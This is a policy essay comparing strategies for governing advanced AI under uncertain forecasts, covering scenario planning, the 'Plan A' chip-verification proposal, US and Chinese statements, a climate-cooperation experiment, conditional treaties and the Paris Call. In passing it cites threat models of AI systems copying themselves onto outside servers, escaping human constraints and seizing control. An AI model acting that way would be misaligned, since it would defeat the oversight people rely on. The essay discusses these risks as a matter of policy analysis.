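Paying now for the ability to act later has a value that analysts can calculate. Suppose the government can spend $1 billion on developing equipment to monitor data centres. If AI turns out to be dangerous, which has a 20 percent chance, it can spend another $4 billion on installing the equipment under an international agreement and prevent $24 billion of damage. (The figures are invented.)

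Doing everything immediately would cost $5 billion for an expected benefit of $4.8 billion, so it isn't quite worthwhile. Developing the equipment and then waiting is much better. The government spends $1 billion for a 20 percent chance of a $20 billion gain, an expected benefit of $4 billion, so its expected net gain is $3 billion.

That result assumes that the evidence arrives in time and the equipment is still usable then. If *q* is the chance of both, the option's expected net value in billions is 4*q* − 1, which is negative when *q* is below 25 percent. For example, *q* is 20 percent if there is a 50 percent chance of timely evidence and, given that, a 40 percent chance that other countries will still sign.

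Monitoring and rehearsed plans are therefore worth more than they appear, because they raise *q* for every other option. Higher stakes lower the *q* at which the option is worth buying. If the damage were $240 billion, a *q* of just over 2 percent would be enough.

### Preparing for the most dangerous case

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) is less drastic than its title, and someone who thinks the worst case is improbable could agree with all its recommendations. Chorev and Predd accept that nobody can know how AI will develop, and they recommend humility in choosing between strategies. They want security leaders, whether bullish or bearish about AI, to be ready to adapt their plans to events that could come this decade. They also want the government to prepare for hard trade-offs and find practical steps that reduce risks and make the country more competitive.

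Chorev and Predd cite the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which upset a president's foreign policy. They argue that officials could foresee many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging consequences. The examples are fair, but they include only crises that happened. A proper test would also count the feared crises that never came and what governments spent preparing for them.

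Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when Russia invaded Ukraine, would begin from the most likely case instead. His essay with Tal Feldman, which Kritik Bakis reposted as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), builds its scenarios from three questions about whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds. Officials would choose a base case, test each policy against it, and hedge against the most dangerous worlds. They would favour policies that work in several worlds or that they can reverse, keep a plan ready for each of the eight, and have the intelligence agencies track which world is emerging.

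This approach differs from middle-case planning because it includes hedges, but its first step could still lead to middle-case planning. In the fishery experiment, people who saw likelihoods were more likely to say they planned for a single future. A busy National Security Council might choose its base case carefully and never finish the other seven plans.

The eight worlds are most useful for finding policies whose value differs from one world to another. If catching up is hard, controls on chip exports can protect an American lead. If AI has limits and copying is easy, the same controls are less useful and could hurt American firms as they compete to spread their systems abroad. Export controls are therefore hard to call a no-regret policy, though both political parties have supported them.

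### Committing to one future

The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, takes almost the opposite approach in *AI 2040* (July 2026). *AI 2040* recommends a single course, Plan A, and describes it year by year. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than in 2030, when it would have arrived if governments had done nothing.

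Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the agreement works. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both can inspect. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. Companies publish their research methods but not their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work). Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability in steps. In the mid-2030s, they pause at the level of the best human experts and use systems at that level for safety research.

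Plan A predicts that a complete halt would collapse within a decade or so. A halt would also give hidden projects longer to catch up. The slowdown that Plan A proposes has a similar weakness, because the world would keep building chips during it. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A, said that a renewed race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

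The proposed remedy is to make progress reversible. China would put its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia. If the agreement failed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if the threat to destroy the chips is reliable, the inspections are reliable, and rapid scaling brings large benefits. The first two conditions would be hard to meet because the two governments don't trust each other.

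Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the coauthors know they face a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China, but still think it is good to recommend what would work. Kokotajlo has since revised the order of events. On a Lawfare podcast in August, he regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China, and said that serious American regulation would make a deal more likely.

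In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) defends using one detailed scenario by arguing that plans meant to fit many futures stay abstract, so nobody works through their trade-offs in any one future and contradictions can remain hidden. This criticism applies to most of the methods used elsewhere, and it is a good objection to lists that rate every measure "valuable" in every scenario. But working through one future can't show how a plan would perform in another, and *A short summary of AI 2040* criticizes the scenario for including too little about slower progress.

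Some of Plan A's measures would do little harm if AI progress were slow. A limit on capability would have no effect if AI never reached it, and the monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. But publishing all research methods would expose American companies' trade secrets and might end the country's lead, to protect against a danger that did not arise. Plan A could address this objection by including a slow-progress scenario.

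### Slow diffusion and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Inventions may come quickly, but organisations take a long time to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience and research that reduces uncertainty. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI proves to be a normal technology, partly because restricting who can build AI concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

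The rapid progress of 2026 is evidence against predictions that capabilities would stall, but it doesn't settle arguments about adoption. A stronger objection to treating slow adoption as a safeguard is that take-off requires very little adoption. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's, and a few companies eager to use AI for research could speed up progress even if hospitals adopted it slowly. Shortages of computing power for experiments might prevent this.

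In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed their disagreement with *AI 2027* in an essay written jointly with some of its authors for the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. They still disagree mainly about whether those systems will arrive soon.

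Some supporters of resilience don't assume that progress will be slow. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries compete over the net benefits of AI, the gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gains $100 billion and loses $40 billion to failures is behind one that gains $80 billion and loses $10 billion. On this view, safety spending can help a country compete. This argument may persuade officials who care little about superintelligence.

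### Where the camps agree, and the dispute over slowing down

Three kinds of measure suit all four positions: government staff who understand advanced AI, reliable information from its developers, and emergency plans. The joint essay supported transparency, audits and more government capacity to follow the industry. Kokotajlo's list of smaller reforms includes government expertise and whistleblower protection, and Freedom of Action would fund monitoring and emergency plans. These measures also fit Chorev and Predd's request for practical steps. Information matters to everyone because, as Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power*, the companies hold most of the knowledge about the models' strengths and weaknesses.

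A September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol reached similar conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that about 80 people from government, industry and research attended. Forecasts discussed there put AGI anywhere from within this decade to ten or 20 years away, and some people thought the concept too vague or distant to deserve attention. "No-regrets" preparation still had broad support. The Federation's resulting options include independent testing, wargames, signposts based on what AI can do, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

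This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of consensus. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, funded the event, and the Federation drew up the options without asking participants to endorse them. People also agree on policies more easily before anyone has to pay for them.

It ends when the question is whether to slow AI down.

| Position | What it would build now | View of slowing development |
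|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Action | Monitoring, verification and emergency plans | Keep it possible without committing to it |
| AGI Rideout | Resilience and military defences | No part of the strategy |
| Worst-case preparation | Plans that leaders can adapt quickly | Compatible with slowing or continuing |
| Plan A | Chip tracking, transparency and domestic regulation | Essential |
| AI as Normal Technology | Resilience and better evidence | Drastic restrictions would probably do harm |

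Narayanan and Kapoor share Plan A's concern about concentrated power but draw a different conclusion about openness. Plan A would let many companies catch up while keeping the weights of the most advanced models private, so that terrorists and secret projects can't use them. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about only a few organisations controlling the technology.

Waiting for evidence could leave too little time to prepare for a verified agreement. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the verification equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so if preparation takes two years, it would have to start by the end of 2026, even without allowing time for negotiation. Someone who expects slow diffusion could support developing the equipment as an inexpensive way to keep a treaty possible, while still opposing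 the treaty itself. That is probably the most promising compromise, though opponents of a slowdown may reasonably fear that a government with the equipment will be tempted to use it.

### What the federal government has adopted

The main federal document is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aims to preserve American leadership by speeding up innovation and construction. It also directs the Commerce Department's AI centre to test advanced models for security risks. The plan calls for scenario planning in one place, where it proposes a Labor Department research hub to study different levels of AI's impact on work. But the plan has no capability scenarios or triggers for policy as a whole, and Mazarr and Agachi do not consider it a comprehensive national strategy.

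The Federation of American Scientists found that federal efforts were fragmented and focused on existing systems, with no robust contingency plans for more dangerous ones. A year after the Capitol meeting, Clark thought that American strategy still mostly resembled Acceleration, which he compared to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Clark's own company is building some of the most advanced AI systems, but his description fits the Action Plan's priorities reasonably well.

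The president's statements on AI risk shifted that autumn. On 4 October 2026 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

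The chip rule is easiest to justify if catching up is hard. It could also gain time if copying is easy, but it works better in some of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds than in others, and the government has not tied it to an indicator of when to tighten or drop it.

The task force could move closer to planning across scenarios. An intelligence director is well placed to track signposts, a job Sullivan and Feldman give to the intelligence agencies, and the director's office already includes the National Counterterrorism Center. But the director doesn't run unemployment insurance, hospitals or the electricity grid, so other departments would have to agree in advance on what to do when a signpost changed. The announcement of a task force doesn't show that they have agreed. A set of scenarios that included slow adoption as well as superintelligence, and assigned named officials and money to each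 trigger, would be evidence of such an agreement.

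## When countries expect different rates of AI progress

A government can hire model testers or rehearse a crisis on its own, but a limit on AI development works only if other governments accept it, and they may expect a different rate of progress. The main AI strategies of the United States, China, the European Union and India don't forecast what AI systems will be able to do in 2031, so readers have to infer a forecast from what each government funds and regulates. Leaders speak more plainly about what they expect but change position more often.

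### Strategies, leaders and experts

America's AI Action Plan emphasises fast construction, which suits strong AI progress, but it does not commit the government to a date for that progress. American officials have disagreed about when to expect it. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Nine months later David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong.

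The best policy can depend on which country's forecast is right. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one towards superintelligence. Selling advanced chips to Chinese companies could help American firms in the first race and be dangerous in the second. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends looser chip controls on the condition stated in its title. Its evidence was that AI progress had plateaued, but the results of 2026 have made that evidence out of date.

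China's published policy has mostly been about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Those targets would make sense even if the models hardly improved. A China Daily (2025) column published before the 2026–30 five-year plan also stressed practical uses, such as remote healthcare, city management and robots for dangerous jobs. But Chinese officials had also considered the extreme case. In September 2024, a national standards committee issued an AI safety framework that listed risks including systems that copy themselves and try to seize control from humans.

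The preamble to the EU's AI Act also mentions models that copy themselves. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, went much further, saying she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026 instead of around 2050. When campaigners asked for the evidence, her officials cited statements by the heads of AI companies, among other things. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, which cover areas such as recruitment rather than the most advanced models. The delay therefore doesn't strictly conflict with her forecast, but few officials seem to have planned around her date.

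India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 put innovation ahead of restraint and rely largely on existing laws, which suits gradual progress. They list loss of control among the risks but give no date for it. A month earlier, NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, had sounded more worried, estimating that employment in technology services could fall from at least 7.5 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031 if the country didn't adapt.

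### Trump's statements, September to November 2026

On 14 September President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax and compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

Less than two weeks later he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Then, on 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The article also reports that the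 White House obtained a voluntary safety commitment the same day from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The new name, "super intelligence", covers every AI system, including simple ones such as email sorters, so it doesn't indicate when superintelligence might arrive. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, but this was a courtesy rather than a sign that the two countries share a forecast.

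In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled AI development (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), China's record of their meeting adds little detail.

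Within ten weeks, the president went from calling the danger a hoax to announcing joint measures against it, but his opposition to binding international rules barely changed. A foreign government could therefore predict American policy better from that opposition than from anything he has said about the danger.

### The *Qiushi* essay

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

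Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The outlet matters because the 2024 safety framework had already described AI trying to seize control. A standards committee can list a remote hazard without senior endorsement, whereas officials across China read *Qiushi* for guidance. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter version, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it was not an editing slip.

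The essay is still weak evidence of what the Chinese government expects by 2031. It gives no date or probability. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and jacquesthibs notes that some people may read the piece as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. 青原 wants to leave industry room to experiment and to use AI to strengthen the real economy, which is nearly the same as the older Chinese emphasis, and does not call for a slowdown.

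Chinese opinion outside the Party's journals is also divided. According to ChinaTechNews, the scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that enormous spending on AI has done little for productivity beyond the technology sector, while the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In September Beijing was still dismissing some American warnings as "fearmongering", but according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

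### How different expectations block a joint policy

Suppose two governments are considering joint controls on AI that would cost each of them $10 billion. If AI takes off, the controls would save each government $100 billion, and otherwise they would achieve nothing. They work only if both governments join. (The figures are invented.)

The first government puts the chance of take-off at 5 percent. It expects a benefit of $5 billion for a cost of $10 billion, so it refuses. The second puts the chance at 40 percent, expects a benefit of $40 billion, and regards the refusal as reckless. The second government could pay $6 billion of the first's costs, and both would then expect to gain, but neither the United States nor China is likely to pay the other to regulate its AI companies.

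A government that expects slow AI progress loses little by asking for another year of evidence. One that expects fast progress may see that request as a refusal, because a year could use up most of the time in which controls would still help.

Suspicion makes both problems worse, because each government may think the other's forecast is a bargaining position. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing has seen calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. People outside China have raised similar concerns. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) took Anthropic's warnings seriously but cautioned against using them as cover for entrenching American companies. A stricter American rule on chips took effect the day Trump spoke in Shenzhen, which probably added to the suspicion.

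American officials could be just as suspicious of the *Qiushi* essay. A country that is behind in AI has little to lose by raising alarm about the technology, and doing so might slow the leader. However, the essay doesn't ask anyone to slow down, which weakens this reading.

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes how such suspicion becomes an argument for doing nothing. The argument is that America must slow down before AI escapes control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't. The claim that China won't slow down is empirical, and Thompson often heard people defend it just after admitting they were not experts on China.

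One remedy is to give more weight to statements that the speaker backs with some sacrifice. A government that opened its leading laboratories to foreign inspectors, or restricted its own companies first, would be much easier to believe than one that only published essays about losing control of AI.

### An experiment with an unknown threshold

Even governments that trusted each other might fail to cooperate if they didn't know where the danger began. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), one of the climate experiments behind Mengesha's argument about AI developers.

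They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, ten of them at €0.10 each and ten at €1. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Players could propose targets and announce what they meant to give, but they didn't have to keep their word.

In some groups, everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips. If each player buys 15 chips, for €6 per player, the group just reaches it. A player who then holds back one chip saves €1 but loses €15, so nobody has a reason to hold back as long as the others buy their 15.

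In other groups, the players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Once the pool held 100 chips, each additional chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the ordinary return, but the chip could cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would have done best to buy all 200, even though each player would have done better to let the others pay.

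Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Groups that knew only the range it fell in gave fewer than 100 chips on average, too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some groups could be anything from €10 to €20, did little to reduce cooperation.

A 2014 follow-up by the same researchers narrowed the range by different amounts. Cooperation hardly improved with modest reductions in uncertainty, but it recovered sharply once the range became small.

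The parallel with AI is uncomfortable, because nobody knows how capable AI systems would have to be to become uncontrollable, and the plausible range is far wider than 100 to 200. But the experiment differs from AI policy in several ways, some of which make its result more worrying for AI and others less.

- Every player had the same odds and knew that the others had them too. Governments start from different odds, which adds a disagreement that the students never faced.
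- Generous players could make up for mean ones. With AI, a single developer who carries on may be enough to cross the line.
- Holding back chips saved the students a few euros. A country that pushes ahead with AI might gain a great deal of money and power before anything goes wrong.
- Ten strangers played once. The United States and China lead AI development between them, have watched each other for decades, and can retaliate.

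The experiment is therefore good evidence that an unknown threshold weakens the incentive to cooperate, but poor evidence of how large that effect would be between two rival powers. Nor does it show that governments can solve the problem by agreeing on an arbitrary limit. The students kept to 150 chips because they automatically lost €15 if they fell short. If a treaty limit is well below the real danger, a country could break it and nothing would happen, so inspections and penalties would have to provide the incentive to comply.

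### Cooperating without a shared forecast

Governments with different expectations can still look at the same evidence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Common tests would at least stop governments from arguing about what existing models can do.

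Governments may still disagree about where AI is heading, as experts with the same data do. The 2014 experiment suggests that evidence that narrows the range only slightly won't make governments much more likely to cooperate. A scientific panel is worth having for other reasons, such as helping countries that can't test models themselves.

Incident alerts are more promising because they don't depend on forecasts of AI progress. If an AI agent breaks into a water company in one country, officials elsewhere want to know about it whether they expect take-off or a plateau. 青原 describes cases from 2026 in which a single flaw in a widely used open model harmed companies in dozens of countries, and inconsistent reporting rules delayed the response. This is one of the few complaints that the Party's journal and an American cybersecurity agency would probably share. Participants in *The Annual AI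 Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN agency ITU, had already asked for shared early-warning systems. But a useful report may reveal a weakness that a rival could exploit, so governments will be tempted to report late or leave out the details.

Countries can also agree on rules for specific uses of AI without agreeing on how fast AI will progress. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A general who thinks AI will stay unreliable and one who thinks it will become too powerful can both support that. However, the agreement has no public verification method, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to pressing a button.

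The most ambitious approach is to agree now on what both sides will do if a signpost appears. The two governments in the example could each spend $1 billion on preparation and spend the remaining $10 billion only if AI reached an agreed level. For simplicity, suppose AI reaches that level only in a take-off. It is uncertain whether controls that start then would be in time. The table shows each government's expected gain in billions of dollars.

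| Agreement | Government that expects a 5% chance of take-off | Government that expects a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Controls now | −5 | 30 |
| Controls at the signpost, 90% likely to be in time | 3 | 31 |
| Controls at the signpost, 50% likely to be in time | 1 | 15 |
| Controls at the signpost, 20% likely to be in time | −0.5 | 3 |

Both governments gain from the conditional agreement if the controls have more than a 30 percent chance of taking effect in time. The sceptical government can sign because it thinks it will probably never have to impose them. The worried government would usually prefer controls now, but it can't have them without the other government, and half of its original gain is better than none. Their disagreement makes this kind of deal easier, since each thinks the other is wrong about whether the controls will ever be imposed.

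The agreement depends on both governments being able to observe the signpost. They could run the same tests on models that companies have released, but an early warning would require testing unreleased models too, and a government might not want to give a rival's inspectors access to those. A country close to the agreed level would also have a reason to make its models look weaker than they are. And either government might withdraw its promise as models neared that level, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

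The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer offers a less automatic model. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s, and to review the limits at least every four years in light of the science. As evidence of the damage grew, they tightened the limits, and by 1992 developed countries had agreed to stop production by 1996. Governments could sign the first treaty without accepting the worst forecast. Ozone was an easier problem than AI, because few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and scientists could measure the damage directly. A four-year review would also be far too slow for AI.

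### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. An early list in Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) had six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The United States, China and India are on neither list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so some American developers have made promises that their government has not.

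The Call is strongest on shared evidence. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They don't have to agree on how fast AI will advance, because the evaluation methods are supposed to keep pace with actual progress.

The wording on incident alerts is softer. The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents consistently, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This falls far short of a duty to telephone another government within 24 hours. The text also mentions "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could become joint signposts if someone defined them.

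The Paris Call sets no deadlines, and none of its measures depend on a signpost. Developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, but the Call doesn't specify a capability at which they would have to use them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth.

The criticism is fair, though some signatories might not have joined the Call if its triggers had been firmer. A reasonable next step would be to attach one modest action to one signal. For example, if two independent evaluators found that a model could copy itself onto outside servers, its developer would have to brief every signatory government within a week. A government that thinks such a finding is unlikely would lose almost nothing by agreeing.

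### The UN's one-year request

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, two weeks after the Paris Call, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted a shared understanding of emerging risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

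None of this requires a common forecast. Guterres also said that no single model for dealing with AI risk would suit every country (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). That flexibility is sensible and resembles what 青原 wants. But it leaves the hardest part undecided, because letting each country choose its own safeguards could result in no joint action at any level of capability.

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. A leader worried about fake videos and one worried about superintelligence both count towards the 135, but they may want quite different treaties.

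The one-year deadline suits a government that expects rapid progress. If the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, systems will handle tasks eight times as long within the year. But a year is very short by UN standards. 青原 points out that negotiating a single global technical standard often takes several years. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring, to build trust. That is good advice if progress is slow, but in a take-off governments could use up the available time on these subjects before they reach the more sensitive ones.

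The politics are also discouraging. Trump had rejected strict regulation four days before the request, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so the next secretary-general will do nearly all of the negotiating. A full framework by November 2027 seems unlikely. A shared definition of a serious incident and a list of officials to call are more realistic, and the American and Chinese governments could start on both through the safety channel they agreed to in September.
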